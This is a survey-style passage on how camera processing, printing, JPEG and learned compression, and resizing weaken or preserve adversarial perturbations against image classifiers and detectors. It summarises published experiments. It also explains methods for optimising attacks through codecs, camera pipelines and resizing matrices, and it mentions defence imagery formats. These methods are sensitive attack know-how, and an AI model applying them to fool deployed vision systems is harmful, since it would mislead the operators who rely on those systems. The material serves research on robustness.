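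Of these steps, demosaicing damages fine patterns the most. A digital perturbation sets three values for every pixel, but the sensor measures only one of them. The simplest method estimates a missing red value by averaging the nearest recorded ones. If there are two, and a perturbation raises one by 8 and lowers the other by 8, the estimate does not change. Averaging also spreads errors, so noise that was independent in each sensor element becomes correlated between neighbours. *ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the full ISP also mixes noise across colours, which makes the noise harder to imitate by adding random numbers to a finished picture.

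**Tone mapping and sharpening.** Tone mapping, which includes the step $\Gamma$, redistributes brightness so that dark areas show more detail. A common curve raises each value $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/2.2. This curve magnifies a small change 5.6 times at 1% of full brightness and roughly halves it at 80%. The curve always rises, so it never turns a brightening into a darkening, and most of the pattern's structure survives. Sharpening increases the difference between a pixel and its neighbours. It can strengthen a fine pattern that the lens has weakened but cannot restore one that the lens has removed.

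### Photographs of printed images

Before 2016, nobody had established whether faint perturbations still worked when a model received them through a camera. Kurakin and colleagues tested this by printing pairs of clean and adversarial images on an office printer and photographing the sheets with a phone. They held the phone by hand in normal indoor light, roughly straight above or in front of the page, without controlling the exact angle or distance. Software then used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photograph and extract the images. The researchers discarded photographs in which the software could not find all four codes, which never removed more than 10% of the images.

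They did nothing to help the perturbations survive. They tested each combination of three attack methods and four perturbation budgets on 102 randomly chosen images. They then repeated the experiment with 102 images selected because the model classified them correctly when clean and misclassified them with at least 80% confidence when attacked. The table gives the destruction rates based on the model's top prediction.

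| Method | Images | ε = 16 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | random | 12.5% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 61.1% |
| Fast | selected | 5.1% | 14.6% | 32.4% | 49.5% |
| Basic iterative | random | 40.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% | 71.7% |
| Basic iterative | selected | 60.0% | 64.7% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Least-likely class | random | 72.2% | 86.3% | 90.3% | 82.1% |
| Least-likely class | selected | 87.5% | 88.9% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

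The crude fast method survived photography best. At a budget of 16, the model correctly classified 36.3% of its randomly chosen images from the files and 36.4% after they were printed and photographed, so the camera gave almost no protection. The least-likely-class method was far stronger than the fast method on files but far weaker on photographs. At a budget of 4, its perturbation had almost no effect after photography, as the model's accuracy rose from 9.8% on files to 75.8% on photographs, just below the 76.8% for photographs of clean images.

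The samples are small. The 12.5% for the fast method is about six images out of roughly 50 successful attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 25%. That uncertainty is much too small to explain the difference from 90.3%.

Selecting the images that fooled the model most confidently, as an attacker who can test images in advance would do, improved survival for the fast method but reduced it for both iterative methods. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods often reach high confidence by subtly adjusting pixels relative to one another, and that photography disturbs these adjustments. Confidence on the exact pixels is therefore a poor guide to how far an image lies from the decision boundary.

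The choice of images may explain part of this result. In the basic iterative test at a budget of 16, photography alone lowered accuracy on random clean images from 81.4% to 72.9%, so some attacks that seemed to survive were probably ordinary errors. The selected clean images were easier, and the model still classified 93.3% correctly after photography. The difference between the random and selected images is probably too small to account for the 20-percentage-point rise in the destruction rate.

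To find out which parts of the process did the damage, the researchers used a computer to apply simpler changes to 1,000 images perturbed with a budget of 16. Changing brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the perturbations from the fast and basic iterative methods, and fewer than 20% of those from the least-likely-class method. This fits with tone mapping, which changes the strength of a pattern more than its shape. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression did more damage, destroying up to 80% or 90% of the perturbations from the iterative methods, but none of the changes destroyed every perturbation.

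Light blur also does little against recent attacks on other kinds of models. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports tests of attacks with budgets of 2 to 8 on detectors of AI-generated images. Slight blur improved the detectors' performance a little, but they still generally misclassified the attacked images.

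### Changing the distance

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, varied the camera's distance, which is a harder test than holding a phone over a sheet of paper. They photographed stop signs from a car, computed perturbations with a budget of 51, about three times the largest in the 2016 photography tests, and printed the altered signs on office paper. They then photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres and ran an object detector on the photographs. They had computed some of the perturbations for this detector and others for a traffic-sign classifier. The third method in the table, L-BFGS, is an older optimisation method that usually makes smaller changes.

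| Computed for | Method | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Fast | 78% | 82% |
| Detector | Iterative | 32% | 86% |
| Detector | L-BFGS | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | Fast | 70% | 22% |
| Classifier | Iterative | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 90% | 100% |

Distance made five of the six attacks less effective. The sixth used a coarser pattern, which Lu and colleagues think was easier to make out from further away. They conclude that a perturbation works best at one distance and loses its effect at others, so a car approaching a sign would misread it only briefly.

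The figures for 1.5 metres are weak evidence because the detector found only 28% of the printed signs at that distance even without a perturbation, compared with 65% at 0.5 metres. The exceptional result comes from a set of 30 signs, and the detector found only nine of them when they were unaltered.

The team also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misidentified the altered signs. It once labelled one a sports ball in two frames, which the researchers attributed to low resolution and ordinary detection error. They admit that their attack on the detector was not ideal, because much of the optimisation acted on outputs unrelated to stop signs. They also did not optimise for a range of distances, unlike Athalye and colleagues, who did so for their printed turtle using expectation over transformation.

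Cheng and colleagues later did so for pedestrians. They found that earlier attacks simulated distance only by shrinking the pattern, which poorly matched its real appearance. Their simulation adds haze, lens blur, averaging by the sensor and the camera's sharpening and contrast filters. It has only 15 adjustable parameters, which they fitted to photographs of printed images taken at several distances.

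Optimising through this simulation showed that the coarse pattern that worked best from nearby conflicted with the one that worked best from far away. The final design therefore used coarse structure for long range and fine texture for short range. These patterns worked against several detectors at distances up to around 41 metres, beyond which the detectors no longer found ordinary pedestrians reliably. The patterns were conspicuous and appeared on patches and clothing, so they provide little evidence about faint perturbations.

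### Optimising through a printer and a camera

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, optimised faint perturbations using a real printer and camera. At each step they printed the current images, photographed the sheet, cropped the images and gave them to the classifier. They used the straight-through estimator to get gradients past the printer and camera.

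The next table shows how many of six images the classifier still labelled correctly after a 12-step iterative attack. Without an attack, it labelled five of the six correctly, both as files and as photographs.

| Budget | Ordinary attack, file | Ordinary attack, photograph | Optimised through the camera, file | Optimised through the camera, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
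| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

With a budget of only 4, the optimised perturbations fooled the classifier on every photograph, but they worked poorly in digital form because the optimisation rewarded success only on photographs. Testing the files directly on the classifier would therefore underestimate the attack. At a budget of 2, the file would look harmless in such a test, because the classifier gave the same five correct answers as it did for the clean images.

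Xu and colleagues tested six images with one office laser printer and one phone, making 113 printouts. An attacker would need the classifier's weights and repeated use of the same camera or a similar one. The researchers found a large gap between the results of their attack on printed images and those of an ordinary attack on digital files. They attribute this partly to imperfect cropping, because their method assumes that each pixel in the photograph corresponds to the same pixel in the file.

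This result does not really contradict that of Lu and colleagues. One team moved the camera but computed its perturbations without accounting for it, while the other optimised through the camera but kept it in roughly the same position. Neither photographed a faint, camera-optimised perturbation over a range of distances, the relevant case for a moving drone. Xu and colleagues did test faint patches, but in a driving simulator that replaced the real lens and sensor. With a budget of 8, the patches lowered a detector's average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false alarms, from 43.3% to 4.2%.

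### Attacks on one camera but not another

Researchers have paid the image signal processor (ISP) little attention. Kühr and colleagues reviewed 42 security papers and placed only five at this stage of the pipeline, three of which concerned image scaling. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) is the most detailed study of the ISP itself. The team attacked two hardware ISPs, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali C71, whose internal workings are proprietary. They could feed in raw images and observe the results, but could not compute gradients.

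Researchers first trained a neural network to copy each image signal processor (ISP). The copies' output looked right, but attacks computed with them often failed on the real hardware. Training matched the copies to the ISPs' pixel values, while an attack depends on how those values change when the raw image changes slightly. For example, raising a raw value by one step might raise the real ISP's output by half a step but lower the copy's by half a step. The two outputs would then differ by only one step, too little to notice, but the copy's gradient would have the wrong sign.

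The researchers solved this by retraining each copy on images like those the attack would produce. They used the first copy to compute trial perturbations of various sizes, passed the altered raw images through the real ISP and added the results to the training data. The retrained copy was accurate on images close to those they wanted to attack, and its gradients worked much better.

They could then look for a perturbation $\delta$ that fooled one camera and left the others alone. If $f$ is the attacked ISP followed by the classifier, $t$ is the target class and each $f_i$ is another ISP followed by the same classifier, the attack minimises

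$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x)\big)$$

within the budget. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and the sum penalises any change in the other cameras' predictions, with weights $\lambda_i$. In the table, the figures for the attacked ISP are the shares of images that the classifier assigned to the target class. The figures for the other ISP are the shares that it misclassified in any way.

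| Attack | Result on Myriad 2 | Result on Mali C71 |
|---|---|---|
| On Myriad 2, ignoring other cameras | 93.5% | 28.4% |
| On Mali C71, ignoring other cameras | 34.3% | 94.4% |
| On Myriad 2, sparing other cameras | 92.2% | 4.3% |
| On Mali C71, sparing other cameras | 4.8% | 93.8% |

Even when the attack was not designed with the other cameras in mind, it usually failed on them. It failed because each ISP turned the same raw image into a different colour pattern, as the finished images show. In one example, the Mali C71 suppressed the perturbation in a dark corner while other ISPs kept it. An operator who investigates a strange detection by running the raw image through a different camera's software might therefore find nothing wrong.

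In this experiment, the researchers added the perturbation to the raw image after capture, so it never passed through a lens. A real attacker would need access to the data between the sensor and the ISP. Kühr and colleagues rate an attack on that connection as low risk because it takes specialised hardware and several experts. According to *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025), an attacker can also use electromagnetic signals to corrupt raw data on its way to the processor, and earlier studies found that the ISP could not remove the interference. However, the published effect is bands of colour, which are much cruder than a pattern calculated pixel by pixel.

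A second experiment by Phan and colleagues included the camera's optics. They showed altered images on a monitor, photographed them with a camera on a tripod and trained a model to reproduce the whole process from the screen to the finished picture. When they tested two lenses with the same image signal processor, attacks aimed at one lens succeeded about 90% of the time, but fewer than 10% also worked on the other. The perturbations had to be larger, about 20 on the 0 to 255 scale, to make up for what was lost during capture. They contained distinctive patterns at particular spatial frequencies, and the researchers think the attack exploited the frequencies that each lens transmits. Because the camera and monitor were both fixed, the experiment does not show whether such patterns would survive a change of position.

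### One pattern for many cameras

An attacker who does not know which camera will be used needs a pattern that works on all of them. Some recent attacks with projected light include a model of the camera for this purpose. *ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) simulates the camera's image signal processor (ISP) when optimising light projected onto a face. *VIPA* (2026) optimises one projection for several viewpoints, using a learned simulation of the projector, scene and camera that includes the camera's brightness curve and the clipping of extreme values.

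Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, provide the clearest comparison between cameras. They trained a network to imitate an image signal processor (ISP) with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and denoising. They then alternated between optimising a visible patch to hide a person from a detector and optimising the ISP settings to make the person detectable again. The final patch therefore had to work under the settings least favourable to it.

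A participant carried the printed patches in front of two ordinary cameras and four phones. An older patch hid the person in 0% to 35% of photographs, depending on the camera. The new one succeeded in 90% to 100%, with an average of 95.8%. Modelling the camera accounts for only part of this improvement, since a version of the new patch made without the ISP network averaged 70.0%. Varying the ISP settings at random during optimisation, as in expectation over transformation, gave 68.3%, no better than leaving the ISP out. Of the two ways of using the ISP network, only searching for the worst settings raised the success rate. With 20 photographs per camera and patch, differences of 5 or 10 points on a single camera mean little, but the gap between the averages is large.

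Wei and colleagues also write that ISP processing inherently weakens attacks, and other researchers have used this idea in a defence that converts images back to raw form. The digital tests by Wei and colleagues are less clear. The older patch hid 19.7% of people in the original images and between 22.9% and 38.3% after four simulated ISP settings. A patch of random noise also hid more people after processing, up to 14.9% instead of 7.3%, so the processing itself caused some of these misses. The simulation left out exposure time, aperture and the sensor's light sensitivity, which all affect noise and blur in real photographs.

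## Still-image compression: JPEG, JPEG 2000 and learned codecs

After a camera produces a colour picture, the camera or a later service usually compresses it. Ordinary lossy compression removes many faint perturbations because it rounds off the fine detail they consist of. It is much less effective against perturbations that an attacker has optimised to survive it.

### How JPEG discards detail

Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, write JPEG out as a series of equations. The encoder works in four steps:

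1. It converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. It averages each colour channel over squares of 2 by 2 pixels, because people see fine detail in brightness better than in colour.
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block as a sum of 64 wave patterns.
4. It divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number.

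Lossless packing follows and changes nothing. The decoder multiplies the whole numbers by the same table and reverses the other steps.

The second step alone removes some perturbations, because opposite changes to neighbouring colour values cancel out, as they do in demosaicing. Most of the other losses happen in the fourth step. For a block $B$, the strength of the pattern with frequencies $u$ and $v$ is the coefficient

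$$C_{u,v} = \frac{1}{4}\,\alpha(u)\,\alpha(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} B_{x,y}\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

where $\alpha(0) = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and $\alpha$ is 1 otherwise. With $Q_{u,v}$ as the table entry, or step, the encoder stores $C_{u,v}/Q_{u,v}$ rounded to the nearest whole number.

The standard brightness table has a step of 16 for the average brightness of the block ($u = v = 0$) and 99 for the highest frequency ($u = v = 7$). A quality setting $q$ scales the whole table, by $50/q$ if $q$ is below 50 and by $2 - q/50$ otherwise. After rounding to whole numbers, the steps are:

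| Quality | Step for average brightness | Step for highest frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 2 | 10 |
| 75 | 8 | 50 |
| 50 | 16 | 99 |
| 25 | 32 | 198 |

Suppose a perturbation adds 24 to the highest-frequency coefficient of a block that has no content at that frequency. In pixels, this is a fine checkerboard with a typical size of 3 on the 0 to 255 scale. At quality 75, the encoder computes 24/50 = 0.48 and stores 0, which removes the change. Adding 24 to the average-brightness coefficient instead brightens the whole block evenly, with the same typical size in pixels. The stored number then rises by 24/8 = 3, and the decoder recovers the full 24.

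Rounding can also magnify a change. Suppose the quantisation step is 50 and the picture's texture puts the highest-frequency coefficient at 24. The encoder stores 0, because 24/50 = 0.48 rounds down. A perturbation that adds 2 raises the coefficient to 26, and 26/50 = 0.52 rounds up to 1, so the decoder produces 50 where the clean picture has 0. An attacker who ignores compression pushes such coefficients past the rounding threshold only by accident, but one who includes compression in the optimisation can look for them.

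### Attacks that ignored compression

Compressing a perturbed image again as a JPEG might restore it, because most image collections consist of JPEG files and the perturbed image probably no longer resembles one. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tested this in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, using the ImageNet validation set and the OverFeat classifier, which classified 58% of the clean images correctly. They attacked each image with the fast gradient sign method and then compressed it at quality 75.

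| Budget | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy after attack and JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG undid most of the damage at a perturbation budget of 1 but little of it at 10. Kurakin and colleagues likewise found that fast-method perturbations of size 16 mostly survived JPEG.

Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether random changes of the same size would work as well as JPEG. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them randomly among the pixels and added them to the attacked image. Accuracy at a budget of 1 fell to 7%, lower than with no processing. JPEG therefore worked because of which details it removed rather than how much it changed the image. The noise itself probably caused some of the fall, but they did not test it on clean images.

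In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) varied the JPEG quality setting on two small-image datasets, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Stronger compression undid more attacks up to a point, after which the attack success rate rose again, probably because the compression itself was causing errors. For DeepFool, an attack that seeks the smallest effective change, the largest improvement on CIFAR-10 came at quality 100, where JPEG quantization discards almost nothing. The researchers suspect that averaging the colour channels removed these perturbations. Rounding pixels to whole numbers may also have contributed.

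Their best-known figures come from a vote among nine models retrained on JPEG images, each of which classified the picture at nine quality levels. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 29.0% to 79.6% under the fast method and from 27.4% to 82.7% under DeepFool. The attacks targeted only the original model, so compression accounts for an unknown part of the gain.

Neither team's attacks took compression into account. The results describe what JPEG does to an attacker who hasn't prepared for it.

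### Attacks optimised through JPEG

Shin and Song included JPEG in the attack. Every step except rounding already had a usable gradient, so they replaced rounding with a smooth approximation. If $\lfloor x \rceil$ is $x$ rounded to the nearest whole number, the approximation is

$$\lfloor x \rceil_{approx} = \lfloor x \rceil + (x - \lfloor x \rceil)^3$$

For example, 2.3 becomes 2.027 instead of 2. The result never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125, but the slope at 2.3 is 0.27 instead of zero, which is enough to guide the optimisation.

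They attacked ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, on 1,000 images and tested the results with a real JPEG encoder. The table shows how often the classifier chose the attacker's target from 1,000 classes, at a budget of 9.

| Attack optimised for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 98.3% | 25.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quality 75 only | 72.3% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
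| All four conditions | 98.5% | 96.3% | 93.4% | 82.9% |

An attack prepared for one quality setting worked well at that setting but hardly at all under stronger compression. Shin and Song removed most of this weakness by preparing the attack for all four conditions. At each step, they combined the gradients for the four conditions, giving the most weight to those where the attack was least effective. The resulting perturbations stayed within the same per-pixel budget, but their overall length was about 12% greater than in the ordinary attack.

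*Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) objects to Shin and Song's method because an attacker may not know the quality setting. It proposes smoother perturbations that better survive compression at unknown settings. The objection applies less to the version of Shin and Song's method optimised for several settings at once.

A later method, *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), protects photographs from unauthorised use in deepfake generators. It uses the straight-through estimator for JPEG's rounding step, and the optimisation then moves the perturbation into the low and middle frequencies that JPEG preserves.

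How much of an attack's effect JPEG removes also depends on the model. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) ran a ten-step iterative attack with a budget of 8 against ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a newer design that divides an image into small blocks. The table gives each model's accuracy on the attacked images after JPEG.

| Quality | ResNet-50, attack ignores JPEG | ResNet-50, attack includes JPEG | Transformer, attack ignores JPEG | Transformer, attack includes JPEG |
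|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 15.3% | 9.4% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 75 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 50 | 96.3% | 18.2% | 15.9% | 3.1% |
| 25 | 98.5% | 20.5% | 56.1% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 97.9% | 20.5% | 92.5% | 4.8% |

At quality 75, a common setting, JPEG protected ResNet-50 against most of the attacks that did not account for compression, but it gave the transformer almost no protection. The perturbations for ResNet-50 may have been weak, since the one-step fast method left that model at 93% accuracy without JPEG. When the attack accounted for JPEG, no quality setting protected either model well.

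These images came from only ten classes that are easy to tell apart, so accuracies would be lower on a harder task. Räber and colleagues also used a differentiable approximation of JPEG in both the attack and the test, which probably favours the prepared attacks. Shin and Song's results with a real encoder suggest that this advantage is modest.

All of this applies only if compression comes after the attack. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, compared the two orders on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Compressing the images after the attack raised a classifier's accuracy from 23.4% to 45.9%, but accuracy was 8.5% when the images were compressed before the attack.

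In Evans and colleagues' comparison at the same nominal budget, accuracy was 8.5% on compressed images and 10.0% on uncompressed ones, so most of the gap between 23.4% and 8.5% probably reflects a difference in budget. This only weakly supports their argument that compression moves images closer to the decision boundary and so amplifies later attacks. Either way, compressing an image does nothing to a perturbation added afterwards.

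### JPEG 2000 and defence imagery

JPEG 2000 replaces the cosine transform with a wavelet transform, which does not need 8-by-8 blocks. In its simplest form, a wavelet transform turns each pair of neighbouring values into an average and a difference. A perturbation that raises one pixel by 3 and lowers its neighbour by 3 changes only the difference, while one that raises both by 3 changes only the average. The encoder applies longer filters of this kind across rows and columns, which gives a half-size version of the picture and three sets of fine detail. It then splits the half-size version in the same way, and repeats this several times.

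In lossy mode, a JPEG 2000 encoder stores details less precisely, starting with those that matter least to the picture. Lossy compression best preserves the small versions of the picture, which contain most of a smooth perturbation. Fine patterns are vulnerable, as in JPEG, but JPEG 2000 leaves no visible block edges to confuse a classifier.

In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Temizel (2018) compared the two formats on 1,000 ImageNet images with Inception v3. They also designed the attacks without accounting for compression. For a fair comparison, they adjusted both encoders so that each changed the attacked image by the same amount, measured as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where a lower PSNR means a larger change. An iterative attack with a budget of 15 reduced accuracy to 1.6% before compression,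 and the table gives accuracy after compression.

| PSNR | Equivalent typical change per pixel value | JPEG | JPEG 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 dB | 7 | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| 28 dB | 10 | 22.9% | 16.4% |
| 25 dB | 14 | 45.2% | 42.9% |
| 23 dB | 18 | 39.3% | 46.1% |

Compression that changed pixels by about 7 hardly affected this attack. Accuracy recovered substantially only when the change approached the size of the perturbation. Aydemir and colleagues suggest that an encoder constrained to stay close to the attacked image also preserves the perturbation.

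They conclude that JPEG 2000 is the more effective format, but the evidence is mixed. Across four attacks at four PSNR levels, JPEG 2000 gave higher accuracy in nine cases, JPEG did in six, and the two tied in one. JPEG 2000 was clearly better only when the researchers made the files as small as their software allowed. At that setting, accuracy against the fast method with a budget of 5 was 63.4% with JPEG 2000 and 47.5% with JPEG, but the JPEG 2000 files were about 5 kilobytes and the JPEG files 9 to 11.5 kilobytes, so JPEG 2000 had simply compressed the images more.

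Defence organisations have adopted JPEG 2000 in their imagery standards. MIL-STD-2500C (US Department of Defense, 2017) defines the National Imagery Transmission Format (NITF), a file format for distributing imagery. According to NGA's *History of NITFS*, NITF 2.1 includes JPEG 2000. The Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats* links NITF's JPEG 2000 profile, a set of rules for using JPEG 2000, to STANAG 4545, the corresponding NATO standard.

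The Defence Geospatial Information Working Group (DGIWG, 2019) has a further profile for images tied to map coordinates. The standards body OGC has published a related profile that the group wrote for defence and intelligence users. Older files may contain ordinary JPEG. The US military standard *Joint Photographic Experts Group (JPEG) Image Compression* (NPFC, 1994), now inactive, specified it for the same family of formats.

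These documents show which formats the systems use, but not how strongly operators compress their images. This matters because ISO/IEC's *Information technology – JPEG 2000 image coding system* (2024) defines both lossy and lossless methods. Lossless compression preserves every pixel exactly, including any perturbation already in the file, so operators who use it to keep detail for analysts get no incidental protection from the codec.

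### Learned codecs

A learned codec replaces the fixed transform with neural networks. An encoder network $E$ turns the image into a compact set of numbers, a step $Q$ rounds them, and a decoder network $G$ reconstructs a picture:

$$\hat{x} = G(Q(E(x)))$$

Developers train the networks to keep both the file size and the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ small. JPEG AI, the first international standard for learned image compression, works on the whole image instead of separate blocks. It has a simpler base mode and a high mode that compresses better but needs more computation.

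Learned codecs can remove adversarial perturbations if the attack did not account for the codec. Räber and colleagues tested ELIC, which is designed for efficiency, and HiFiC, which is trained to produce realistic-looking pictures. Under such an attack with a perturbation budget of 8, the transformer's accuracy was 96.8% after ELIC and 98.4% after HiFiC, compared with 56.1% after JPEG at quality 25.

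Much of this advantage may come from stronger compression. The learned codecs used about 0.15 bits per pixel, compared with 0.78 for JPEG. When JPEG quality was lowered to 10, it used 0.48 bits per pixel and accuracy on adversarial images reached 92.5%. However, the learned codecs kept clean accuracy above 99% at their smaller file sizes, whereas JPEG at quality 5 reduced it to 94%. When the attack included the codec, the transformer's accuracy fell to 19.6% with ELIC and 8.0% with HiFiC.

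Because JPEG AI is a neural network, an attacker can also make the codec itself distort the picture. Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI*, tested three development versions of the standard with attacks that used the codec's own weights. JPEG AI was more robust than most of the other learned codecs, and version 6.1 was more robust than 5.1. Attacks computed for one version still affected others. Attacked images also produced larger files, even when the attack was not designed to increase file size, because the perturbation acts as noise that the codec has to store.

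*NIC-RobustBench* (Bychkov, Abud and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ten kinds of learned codec, including JPEG AI 7.1. It measured how much each codec increased the visible difference between a clean and an attacked image, in points of VMAF, a quality score with a maximum of 100. For attacks that tried to make the decoded picture differ from the attacked one, the average increase was 2.8 points for MBT-2018, an older and smaller codec. It was 7.7 for JPEG AI's high mode, 9.7 for its base mode and 40.1 for CDC, which reconstructs images with a diffusion model. Kovalev and colleagues had found the high mode less robust than the base mode in earlier versions of JPEG AI, so which mode is more robust may depend on the version or the test.

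Larger codecs were generally easier to attack. Within a family of codecs, those that compressed the most were the most robust, probably because they blur away fine patterns.

A distorted image does not necessarily cause errors in the model that receives it. When Bychkov and colleagues passed the decoded images to a classifier, accuracy fell by more than 5 percentage points for only four of 38 codec variants. The largest fall was 18.7 points, for a variant of the QRes-VAE codec. A standard object-detection score also fell by more than 5 points for only five variants, although they describe detection as significantly affected. These attacks targeted image quality. An attacker who wants a wrong label would do better to optimise for that label through the codec, as Räber and colleagues did.

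*Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) studies a rarer failure that could be harder to notice, in which perturbations make different images compress to the same file. The decoder would then produce the same picture for both, and no one could tell from the file which image had been compressed.

The most relevant measurement for JPEG AI, how often a perturbation aimed at a classifier or detector survives compression, is missing. Räber and colleagues did not test the new standard, and Bychkov and colleagues left it out of their classification and detection tests.

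## Resizing to the model's input size

After decompressing an image, software usually shrinks it to the size that the model accepts, such as 224 by 224 pixels for VGG-19 or 299 by 299 for Inception v3. Shrinking removes most of a perturbation computed for the large image. But it gives little protection against an attacker who knows the resizing method, because they can compute the perturbation at the small size and transfer it to the large image. Some resizing methods skip most of the pixels, which lets an attacker hide a different picture in the file.

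### Resizing as a matrix

The common methods compute each output value as a weighted sum of input values. If $x$ is a column listing all the values in one colour channel of the large image, the small image is

$$z = Mx$$

Each row of the matrix $M$ contains the weights for one output pixel, which add up to 1. For an image shrunk from 1024 to 224 pixels a side, $M$ has 50,176 rows and 1,048,576 columns, and nearly all its entries are zero.

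Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one input pixel for each output pixel. Bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of a 2-by-2 block, and bicubic resizing combines a 4-by-4 block, with small weights at the edges, some of them negative. Area resizing averages everything in the square that the output pixel covers, here about 21 pixels.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, derived a limit on how much of the image such a method can use. If the image shrinks by a factor $\beta$ in each direction and the method combines pixels in a window $\sigma$ pixels wide, the share of pixels it uses is at most

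$$r \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

Here $\beta$ is 1024/224, or about 4.57. They also read the code of three widely used imaging libraries. OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the bilinear and bicubic windows at a fixed width, while Pillow widened them in proportion to $\beta$. Applying the formula to their findings gives these shares for the 1024-pixel image:

| Method | OpenCV and TensorFlow | Pillow |
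|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Bilinear | at most 19% | 100% |
| Bicubic | at most 77% | 100% |
| Area | 100% | 100% |

Two programs that both use "bilinear" resizing can therefore treat the same file very differently.

### Losing a perturbation, and carrying one back

Like blurring, resizing is linear, so only $M\delta$, the resized perturbation, can affect the model's answer. Suppose an attacker changes each pixel of the large image by 8 steps, up or down independently of the other pixels. Nearest-neighbour resizing discards 95.2% of these changes. The rest keep their full strength, but the attacker chose them for a different grid of pixels, so they act much like random noise. Area resizing averages about 21 changes at a time, which reduces the typical change from 8 steps to about 1.7.

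An attacker who knows $M$ can avoid this loss. They first compute an altered small image $z'$ at the model's own resolution, and then look for the smallest change to the large image that produces it:

$$\min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(x + \delta) = z'$$

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, show that this problem has an exact solution:

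$$\delta = M^{+}(z' - Mx), \qquad M^{+} = M^{\top}(MM^{\top})^{-1}$$

The matrix $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$, and the formula on the right holds when no row of $M$ is a linear combination of the others. For nearest-neighbour resizing, $MM^{\top}$ is the identity matrix, so $M^{+}$ is $M^{\top}$. The solution then puts each change into the one pixel that the method copies and leaves the others unchanged.

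Suppose a row of four pixels shrinks to one, and an attacker wants to raise that output pixel by 8. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the attacker raises one input pixel by 8, so the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 8. Bilinear resizing averages the two middle pixels, so the attacker raises both by 8, for a length of $8\sqrt{2}$, or about 11.3. Area resizing averages all four, so the attacker raises all four by 8, for a length of 16. The length grows as the method uses more pixels, but no pixel has to change by more than 8.

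When a resizing method weights pixels unequally, the shortest solution can exceed the perturbation budget. For example, if two pixels have weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the shortest solution raises them by 9.6 and 3.2, which exceeds a budget of 8. The attacker can stay within the budget by raising both by 8. The formula also leaves out rounding and the valid range of pixel values, so the transferred perturbation may be slightly inexact.

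Sitawarin and colleagues measured the benefit on ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, using an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The table gives the average length of the perturbation in the large image, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Without resizing, the average was 3.6.

| Resizing from 1024 to 224 | Attack ignores resizing | Attack at the model's resolution, carried back |
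|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |

For nearest-neighbour resizing, knowing the method let the attack avoid almost all of the extra perturbation that resizing otherwise required. The unprepared attack needed a perturbation 4.5 times as long, close to the ratio of 1024 to 224, as expected if it changed every pixel by the same amount, including those that resizing discards. In both cases, the pixels that resizing kept typically changed by about 2.4 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

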